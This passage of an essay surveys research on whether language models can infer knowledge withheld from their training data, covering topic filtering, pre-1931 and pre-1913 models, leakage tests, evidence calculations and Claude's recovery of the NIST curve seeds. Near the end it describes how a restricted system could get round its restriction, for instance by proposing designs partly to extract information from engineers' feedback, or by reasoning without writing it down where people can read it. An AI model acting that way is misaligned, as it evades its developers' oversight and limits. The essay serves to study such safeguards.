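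The knowledge seems to have been absent rather than hidden. When O'Brien and colleagues finetuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, their scores on the withheld subject did not change. The same finetuning quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains an ordinary model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. The filtered models were also substantially resistant to direct training on the subject, using 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

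Putting the information in the prompt was far more effective. The researchers had an AI write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, which were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, which shows that a model can use a text on a subject that its developers tried to keep out of its training data. However, this was mostly a reading test because the abstract contained the answer, so it doesn't show whether the models could have reasoned further about the subject.

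O'Brien and colleagues also had an AI write false versions of the roughly 24,000 documents behind their list of terms. They mixed these into the last stage of training, hoping to make the filtered models' ignorance more durable, but the models' scores on the subject often rose instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit quirks of the test. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place. Either way, a higher score does not prove that a model has recovered what was removed.

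They also hypothesize that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. General tendencies, such as producing toxic language, seem harder to filter out, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to show them.

### Removing individual words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine but keep the rest of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Because a document about something else can contain a few sentences of medicine, they filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

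A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to mark it as medical or not, since "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program. The researchers then tried loss masking, in which the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, and removal, which also replaces those tokens with a blank marker in the input. Removal makes some sentences incoherent, but loss masking might let a model learn something about medicine from how medical words affect the surrounding text.

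Removal had the larger effect. The 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and not noticeably worse in other sciences. Their answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense, such as the statement that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". However, Rathi and Radford found that unfiltered models below 1.8 billion weights were too weak for these exams to be informative, so filtering probably couldn't have lowered the largest models' exam scores by much.

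The factor of 7,000 compares filtered models with unfiltered ones. Both got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but the unfiltered models improved faster, so the factor grew with model size. The filtered models' improvement may come partly from general skill with English, partly from biology, and partly from medical words that the classifier missed, but the experiment can't separate these sources.

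### What slips through a filter

The words a filter misses could matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 could produce some basic French, although its developers had trained it on English documents. The French came from stray fragments, such as the phrase "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" quoted by a speaker in an English text. No document taught French, and a filter that judges whole documents would have kept nearly all of them.

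The best classifier in the medical study mislabeled 11% of tokens. When the researchers randomly added slightly more errors, the filter became much less effective. They could compensate by removing everything that looked even slightly medical, but this also made the models worse at other subjects. They warn that the trend with size might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a subject from a few examples that get past the filter or appear in its prompt.

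Even a perfect classifier would miss some of the text that should be removed, because it looks for text *about* medicine, while the aim is to remove text that makes a model *better* at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this difference, and that some influential text contains no medical knowledge at all. A model would have to infer a latent fact from this kind of evidence.

In one experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the training tokens. A weak filter removed only text labelled as biology, and a strict one removed more. When trained further on biology, the model trained with the weak filter relearned the subject in 325 steps, and the one trained with the strict filter took 350. This small difference suggests that the extra text removed by the strict filter contained little implicit biology, though relearning speed is only an indirect measure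 of what a model has inferred about a subject.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that read protein sequences instead of text. The researchers withheld one category of proteins from a model with 3 billion weights, then finetuned it on a mixture that included that category. The correlation between its predictions for these proteins and laboratory measurements was still 0.063 lower than an unfiltered model's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On other proteins the difference was 0.010, which could be chance. Pretraining on the withheld sequences closed the gap. Training on the filtered data also helped somewhat, so the remaining proteins may carry some information about the withheld ones. The 0.063 gap is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

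A model may also be able to detect that a subject is missing. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the hidden states of filtered models to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well as those trained on unfiltered models, especially at larger model sizes, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate words seen in training from unseen words. On this account, a filtered model distinguishes the withheld subject from other subjects but represents little of its content.

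### Programming with a model from 1930

A date divides knowledge more cleanly than a subject does, at least in principle, because nothing written in 1930 can report what happened in 1940. Economists were early users of models with a cutoff date, because a model that forecasts share prices should not be trained on text that reports the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT and Ranke-4B. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

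The largest historical model in these studies is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court judgments. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text.

Levine and colleagues used a series of such models to test whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program. They prompted each model with a few short Python programs, followed by a problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, but the number rose slowly and steadily with more training computation.

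Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by copying the line and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, and ciphers and subtraction were familiar long before 1930. But a model that copies the example with small random changes might also produce the right program in 100 attempts. The experiment is better evidence that a model can adapt an unfamiliar notation from a few examples than that it can work out how to program.

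### Reactions to later events

To see what a model expects of the future, researchers can measure how surprising it finds descriptions of real events. Surprise here is the number of bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ *P*(text) / number of bytes in the text

*P*(text) is the probability the model gives the whole description. Dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. A score of 1 means the model gave each byte a probability of one half on average, and higher scores mean lower probabilities.

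Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise increased after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The delay could have causes other than foresight about the 1930s and 1940s, because descriptions of those decades contain more names and institutions that already existed in 1930, and some later text had leaked into the training data. New vocabulary alone would produce some of the later rise, so these results provide little evidence about whether the model could have predicted an event by reasoning.

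When asked directly, talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely. It describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. But Levine and colleagues report that the model has learned some details of that war, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A model's denial in one conversation is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

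### How later knowledge leaks in

When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but could not have guessed the titles of the laws. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering of the training data.

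The developers describe two common ways that later text gets into training data meant to come only from before 1931. A modern document may carry a wrong date, or an old book may include a later introduction or footnotes. They used a classifier to look for short sequences of words that would be out of place in that period, but it let some documents through.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from the Harvard Library's digitised books. The model's answers nevertheless included facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both answers to journals and similar series. The library dates a single book by its year of printing but can date every volume of a series by the first,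 so a periodical that began before 1913 could bring in volumes printed half a century later.

Even the tools for preparing the text can add modern knowledge. Software has to read old books from scanned pages. Conventional software makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computation on text typed by people. AI systems read more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts.

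Turning the model into a chatbot is another risk, because developers usually use modern AI to do it. Talkie's developers used Claude to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and the 7-billion-weight version answered in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building every training answer from a passage written before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

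### Testing for leaks

Luo and colleagues also used Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries to test for leaks. They described 1,744 events to the model and asked it to explain each one and give its year. A modern AI judged the answers under two rules. The strict rule required the right year and correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed rule did not require the year. A correct answer shows knowledge if the event came before the cutoff and suggests a leak if it came after.

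| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before chat training | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after chat training | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, before chat training | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
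| TypewriterLM, after chat training | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The test evidently misses some leaks. Scores for later events are low, and talkie scored zero under the strict rule, even though its developers had found that it contained information about the Second World War and its aftermath. Luo and colleagues point out that a model's failure to recall later events is informative only if it can recall events from before its cutoff, and most of these models recall very few. They also note that the test would not detect less factual leaks, such as later social values.

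The two rows for talkie differ by a factor of 12 in strict recall of earlier events. Chat training mainly taught the model to answer questions and probably added few of these facts, so most of them must already have been in the weights when the model scored 2.9%. Researchers who had tested only the first version would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge it contained.

### Later discoveries

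One ambitious test for these models is whether they can arrive at a discovery or invention that came after their cutoff. Levine and colleagues plan to try this with talkie but give no results. They mention the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as possible targets. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model with a cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

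Leaked text would do the most damage in tests of discovery, since a single later physics book in the training data could make recall look like discovery. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, was trained on some text from after 1900. The card describes a cleaner version, made by taking a base model trained only on pre-1900 text and training it further on pre-1900 physics. This version is an intermediate step towards a reinforcement learning stage called "discovery RL", and the card reports no discoveries.

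Such a model may fail because it isn't very capable. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, talkie scored 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3%, where guessing gives about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 77.4%. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's two versions scored 20 and 23 for knowledge, while two leading modern models, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 94 and 98. Talkie did much better in the same study when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which again suggests that it knows more than it can express.

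Part of the gap comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues had an AI rewrite everyday scenes from the HellaSwag benchmark in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

Comparing Talkie with its modern twin gives the best estimate of how much the missing evidence matters, because the two models have the same design and used the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, mainly on knowledge, but about as well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. When Levine and colleagues left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect the rest comes from badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

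## How much evidence the inferences needed, and what carries over to restricted systems

A model can miss a conclusion because its data contain too little evidence or because it makes poor use of the evidence it has. A more capable model overcomes only the second problem, so designers of restricted systems need to know which problem they are relying on. One way to find out is to calculate the least evidence an ideal reasoner would need to answer a question, and compare it with the evidence the model had. *Connecting the Dots* suits this comparison because its researchers generated all the finetuning data themselves and give exact counts.

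### Evidence needed and evidence used

In the city task, one exact distance from a known city places the hidden city on a circle. A distance from a second known city gives another circle, and the two cross at no more than two points. A third distance shows which point is right, unless the three known cities lie on one great circle. In that case, mirror-image points on either side of the great circle have the same three distances.

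The researchers added errors of up to 200 km in either direction to the distances in the finetuning data, so three distances would often be too few to identify the hidden city. Two of the paper's examples put the city 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. Paris and London fit both almost equally well, because their distances from Sydney differ by less than 40 km, as do their distances from Santiago. Chicago is a better reference point because it is about 6,650 km from Paris and 6,350 km from London, but the added errors could hide even that difference.

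Averaging over more distances reduces the error. An error spread evenly between −200 and +200 km has a standard deviation of 400/√12, or about 115 km, and rounding raises this to about 120 km. With *n* distances from cities in all directions, each with an independent error, the estimated position is off by about 120/√(*n*/2) km north to south and by the same amount east to west. Twelve distances reduce this to about 50 km. Paris and London are more than 300 km apart, so a dozen distances would usually be enough to tell them apart.

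For the coins, the answer depends on how certain one wants to be. Suppose a test should wrongly call a fair coin biased only 5% of the time, and should catch a coin that lands heads 70% of the time in 80% of cases. The standard formula for the number of flips is

*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5))² ≈ 46.6

which rounds up to 47. The paper has no figure for this comparison. Its appendix does calculate that telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin takes at least 122 flips to be right 90% of the time, and 200 to be right 95% of the time.

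| Question | Least evidence | Finetuning examples | Used ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city, from exact distances? | 3 distances | 500 cities × 2 question types × 5 phrasings + 45 = 5,045 | 1,700 |
| Which city, from distances with errors? | About 12 distances: 120 ÷ √(12/2) ≈ 50 km | 5,045 | 420 |
| Is the coin fair or 70% heads? | 47 flips | 6,000 ÷ 4 coins = 1,500, each shown 4 times | 32 |
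| Is the coin 70% or 80% heads? | 122 flips | 1,500, each shown 4 times | 12 |
| Which linear function? | 2 pairs of numbers | 96,000 ÷ 19 functions ≈ 5,050 | 2,500 |
| Which two rules out of five? | 6 documents: 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 97% chance that both rules appear | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| What are the eight parity variables? | 8 independent sums, one for each unknown | 32,000 | 4,000 |

These ratios understate how efficiently the models used evidence. The least-evidence figures are for a reasoner who already knows what kind of answer to look for. For example, two pairs determine a function only if the reasoner knows it is linear, since countless curves pass through any two points. The finetuned models also had to learn new names and a new answer format from the same examples that contained the evidence.

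The researchers also didn't try to minimize the number of examples, and they leave finding the minimum to later work. The 5,045 examples per city were enough, but the study can't show whether 500 would have been.

Many of the examples repeated each other. In the city task, each fact came in five phrasings. In the function task, about half of the examples were plain pairs of an input and an output. With 19 functions and 198 possible inputs, each pair appeared about 13 times on average. This repetition doesn't seem essential. In the version with large constants, the inputs came from a range of nearly 4,000 numbers, so each pair appeared less than once on average, but the models could still define *x* + 883.

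The coin data were cleaner than real flips because the researchers set the number of heads to match the intended bias exactly, which removed sampling error. With 1,500 flips, a 70% share of heads is more than 15 standard errors from 50%, easily enough to distinguish a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 could tell the biased coins from the fair ones using the same data, but GPT-3.5 couldn't, so its failure was due to the model's limits rather than a lack of evidence.

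### The cost of computation and storage

GPT-3.5 failed to name the city from up to 200 examples in its prompt, and here too the limit was the model rather than the evidence. The researchers chose examples that involved the most populous known cities. If half of the 200 were distances, an ideal reasoner could have placed the city to within about 17 km.

GPT-3.5 could do little computation because it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A current model that can run code could check every large city in the world against the distances in about a second. It would then need about as many distances as the geometry requires to identify the city.

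Finetuning, unlike prompting, has to store new information in the model's weights. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so learning a fact can take many repetitions. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how repetition affects storage in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models could store about two bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

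Those figures describe models filled to capacity. Adding a few facts to a large, already trained model seems to take less. Balesni and colleagues finetuned models on invented marriages and birthplaces, stating each fact in 30 phrasings and perhaps showing each phrasing more than once. The models recalled nearly all of the facts.

So a model may need anywhere from a few dozen to a thousand exposures to store a fact that its training text states outright. The 5,045 examples used for a city that no example names are between 5 and 170 times as many. That is less excessive than it seems when compared with the three distances that geometry requires.

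### Learning unfamiliar rules by acting

These models are all old, and newer ones can learn from much less. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The system must act to find out what its actions do and what its goal is. The test therefore comes closer to measuring learning from scarce evidence than a test of stored knowledge would.

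When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to foundation results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of that rise may come from practice, since developers could have trained their newer models on similar games. By Chollet's definition, skill from extra experience is not the same as efficient learning. Even so, a system that has learned how to explore unfamiliar environments will need less evidence in the next one.

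### Tracing the origin of ten numbers

In October 2026, Claude worked out a fact that no document stated, from a small amount of evidence that nobody had prepared for the purpose. The case concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which websites and software makers use to prove their identity. The curves in question are equations of the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

where "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number *p*. According to Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, nearly every value of *b* gives a secure curve, as far as anyone knows, but someone could in principle choose one that weakens the encryption.

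NIST, the US standards agency, published its curves in 2000. The designers produced each *b* by putting a 160-bit number, the curve seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose the output. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the curve seeds without saying where they came from, so it might have tried many until one produced a weak curve. Cook notes that the NSA put a hidden weakness in another standard, a random number generator.

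The best earlier explanation of the ECDSA curve seeds, quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He remembered making them by hashing a joke along the lines of "Bob and Jerry rule". Nobody could find the exact sentence, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for it.

As Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes.

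*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the random number generators that came with the C programming language in the 1990s. Claude then wrote software to test whether pieces of each curve seed looked like successive outputs of such a generator. In some of the seeds, every 32-bit group started with a zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 times. A generator called lrand48 produces this pattern because it outputs 31 bits at a time.

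The generator works by repeating one step:

*X*ₙ₊₁ = (*aX*ₙ + *c*) mod 2⁴⁸

Here *X* is the generator's 48-bit state, and *a* and *c* are fixed constants. Each output is the first part of the state. For the most commonly used curves, the NSA's program had kept fewer bits of each output, so the trace was harder to see. Claude recovered the states with lattice reduction, a standard method for this kind of problem. It then ran the steps backwards until it reached a state of the form the generator has just after a program starts it.

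Solinas had misremembered the starting values, which were clock readings. All ten curve seeds of this type, five from NIST and five from a related standard, came from six moments between May 1997 and April 1998.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result by independently rewriting the procedure. The program started the generator with the current time, took 20 bytes of output, and tested whether they led to a valid curve. If they didn't, it took the next 20. P-256, the most widely discussed curve, came from the 1,842nd group of bytes after the generator was started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

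The discovery also settles most of the suspicion about the NSA. There are about 2²⁶ seconds in two years, and Valsorda allows another factor of 2⁴ for choosing among the first 16 usable candidates. This would have left the agency "barely 30 bits of freedom", too few to aim for a rare kind of weak curve. A technique two cryptographers proposed for doing so needs about 70 bits.

### Why a few numbers were enough

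Claude had very little data. There were ten curve seeds of the main type, each 20 bytes long. But the constants *a* and *c* are public, so the only unknown was the 48-bit state. Six bytes of a curve seed are enough in principle to determine that state, and a single seed contains more than three times as many.

A right answer was also easy to recognise. Testing every second of 1997 and 1998 as a starting time, with 10,000 groups of bytes for each, would produce about 2³⁹ candidates. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible curve seeds, so the chance that any candidate matches a given seed by accident is about 1 in 2¹²¹. One match is therefore enough to confirm the answer, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

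The generator's weakness also let Claude confirm part of a guess before it had the rest. The zeros pointed to lrand48 before Claude knew any starting time. People searching for Solinas's joke could not confirm a partial guess, because a sentence with one wrong comma produces a hash as different from the right one as any random sentence does. Someone who guessed nearly the right words would not have known they were close.

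Cook warns against reading too much into the case. The search took a lot of brute force, and Cook regards even the choice of what to check as brute force at a higher level. That is fair, but a system that can think of many plausible explanations and test each one with little effort will uncover many latent facts. People also tend to announce only the puzzles an AI solves, so this success is weak evidence of how often such attempts work.

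Valsorda and Anthropic still don't know why the NSA's program skipped some usable curve seeds. Valsorda's list has 21 usable seeds up to the last one the agency published in each run. The agency published 10 of these and skipped 11. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug and a second use of the same generator, and found none that fits well.

The evidence on this point is much weaker. The 21 decisions to publish or skip give at most one bit each, whereas a single curve seed gives 160 bits. There is also no short list of possible reasons to test, and a complicated enough rule could match 21 decisions by chance.

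### The worst-case and realistic views

A designer who takes the worst-case view plans for a system that can draw inferences from the least possible evidence. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, the classic statement of this view, argues that even Einstein, who used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, was still extremely inefficient in absolute terms. In its falling-apple example, three webcam frames are enough to suggest general relativity, though the reasoner might still consider Newton's mechanics more likely.

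titotal disputes this passage, and the physics is a serious obstacle to it. Over a fall of one metre near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly a billionth of a metre. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, about a million times as much. The frames therefore can't favour general relativity, and Newton's theory is far simpler to write down.

Data help test a theory only to the extent that they would be different if the theory were false. Nearly all of the bits in a picture of an apple would be the same whether or not general relativity were true. Someone defending Yudkowsky might point out that a few images contain megabytes of data, while a short computer program could state the equations of general relativity, but this comparison ignores how few of those bits bear on the theory. Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would *consider* the theory,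 which is easier to defend. An unlimited reasoner can consider any hypothesis, though it still needs evidence to tell which one is true.

The worst-case view still leaves the designer some hope, because no amount of intelligence can extract a subject from data that have no bearing on it. But data often bear on people in ways that are easy to miss. In Yudkowsky's essay, people notice that the alien signal comes in sets of four 8-bit groups, and guess that the senders see four basic colours. Similarly, an ordinary image file gives three colour values for each pixel because human eyes have three kinds of colour-sensitive cells. A picture of an apple is therefore quite good evidence about the eyes of the people who designed the camera, even though it is poor evidence about relativity.

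The realistic approach is instead to start from what comparable systems have managed and add a margin. In the finetuning experiments, the evidence used was 12 to 4,000 times the minimum needed. A designer who treats the amounts used as a safe limit is assuming that future systems won't close that gap. Claude had already nearly closed it with the curve seeds, written reasoning and tools.

### Starting without the background knowledge

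Most of the experiments overstate what a truly restricted system could infer, because the models had already learned so much about the answer in earlier training. Picking out one of 1,000 familiar cities takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Once GPT-3.5 had identified the city, it could supply the country, language and food from that training. A system with no knowledge of France could still calculate where City 50337 lies relative to other places, but it could not work out from distances what people eat there.

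The same applies to Gemini, which had already learned English and a good deal about how languages work before it was given the Kalamang grammar. Models trained on data that left out a particular subject or recent history also fit this pattern, since they showed little sign of inferring what was missing.

However, the data can sometimes still determine the answer when background knowledge is missing. The curve seeds allow a rough calculation of how much difference that knowledge makes. Suppose Claude had known this type of generator but not the constants *a* and *c*, each a number of up to 48 bits. There would have been 144 unknown bits instead of 48, and the minimum evidence would have risen from 6 bytes to 18. A curve seed has 20 bytes, so the answer would still have been in the data, though finding it would have taken far more computation. If Claude had known nothing about such generators,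 it would also have had to invent the idea.

A restricted system will probably still know much about subjects close to the one removed. For example, someone might remove human psychology but keep economics, game theory and ape behaviour because the system needs them for its work. The system would then start with good guesses about people and need evidence only to choose among them. How much protection a restriction gives therefore depends heavily on which related subjects the system still knows.

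### Clues that nobody planted

In the finetuning experiments, every example was relevant and nearly all followed a few fixed patterns, whereas an ordinary training set mixes the clues with vast amounts of unrelated text. *Connecting the Dots* acknowledges that this could make inference harder, but adds that more varied text might also help. It also says that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer hidden facts in situations that matter for safety, which would take much more complex reasoning.

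The designer of a restricted system probably benefits when clues are scattered, at least while the model learns only through training. But training sets are so large that even a tiny share of one can be a lot of text. If 1% of a 10-trillion-token set concerns the forbidden subject, a filter that misses only one in a million of those tokens still leaves 100,000, about the length of the entire Kalamang grammar.

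Whether the system can use those 100,000 tokens depends on whether they appear in its training data or in a prompt. In training, each of the remaining facts might appear only once or twice, while storing a fact seems to take dozens or hundreds of exposures. In a prompt, one exposure is enough. If the system can search its own training documents, or any archive that went through the same filter, it can gather the remaining facts and reason about them together. A filter that is good enough for training data may therefore be too weak for documents the system can search.

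The curve seeds also show why it is risky to rely on the absence of planted clues. Nobody had arranged for the seeds to be informative, and the only public testimony was misleading. Their origin could still be inferred because an ordinary program had left regularities in them that its users didn't notice.

### Reasoning, tools and feedback

The city experiment did not allow written reasoning or tools, so its results are a poor guide to systems that have them. The software around a model also affects its score. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup but 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A designer who tests a bare model may badly underestimate what it can do in a better setup.

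A system that can act has a further advantage because it can choose its evidence, whereas the finetuned models were trained on whatever distances they were given. Such a system could identify one city out of 1,000 with 10 yes-or-no questions if each question ruled out half of the remaining cities.

Feedback of this kind could undo a restriction even if nothing in the training data violates it. In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, engineers inspect the transit networks that a system designs. If they tell the system whether they like each design, each verdict gives it up to one bit about human preferences. After 1,000 verdicts it could have up to 1,000 bits on the subject its developers left out, and it could propose designs partly to learn more. The developers would have to restrict what the system learns from the results of its actions as well as the documents it reads.

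Written reasoning helps the designer because people can read it and catch a forbidden inference, but it helps less as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

### Estimates that go out of date

Models' ability to infer is improving quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 79% in about eight months. If a designer had tested the leading models in March 2026 and concluded that they couldn't learn unfamiliar rules by acting, that conclusion would have been out of date before the end of the year.

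Better models cannot overcome a real shortage of evidence. After only 20 flips, even an ideal reasoner deciding whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time will be wrong about 18% of the time. A restriction that rests on a limit like this would hold for any future system. The limit is easy to calculate for coins because flips are the only kind of clue. Nobody has a list of all the kinds of clue to human psychology, so nobody can yet say how scarce the data would have to be to prevent reliable inferences about it.
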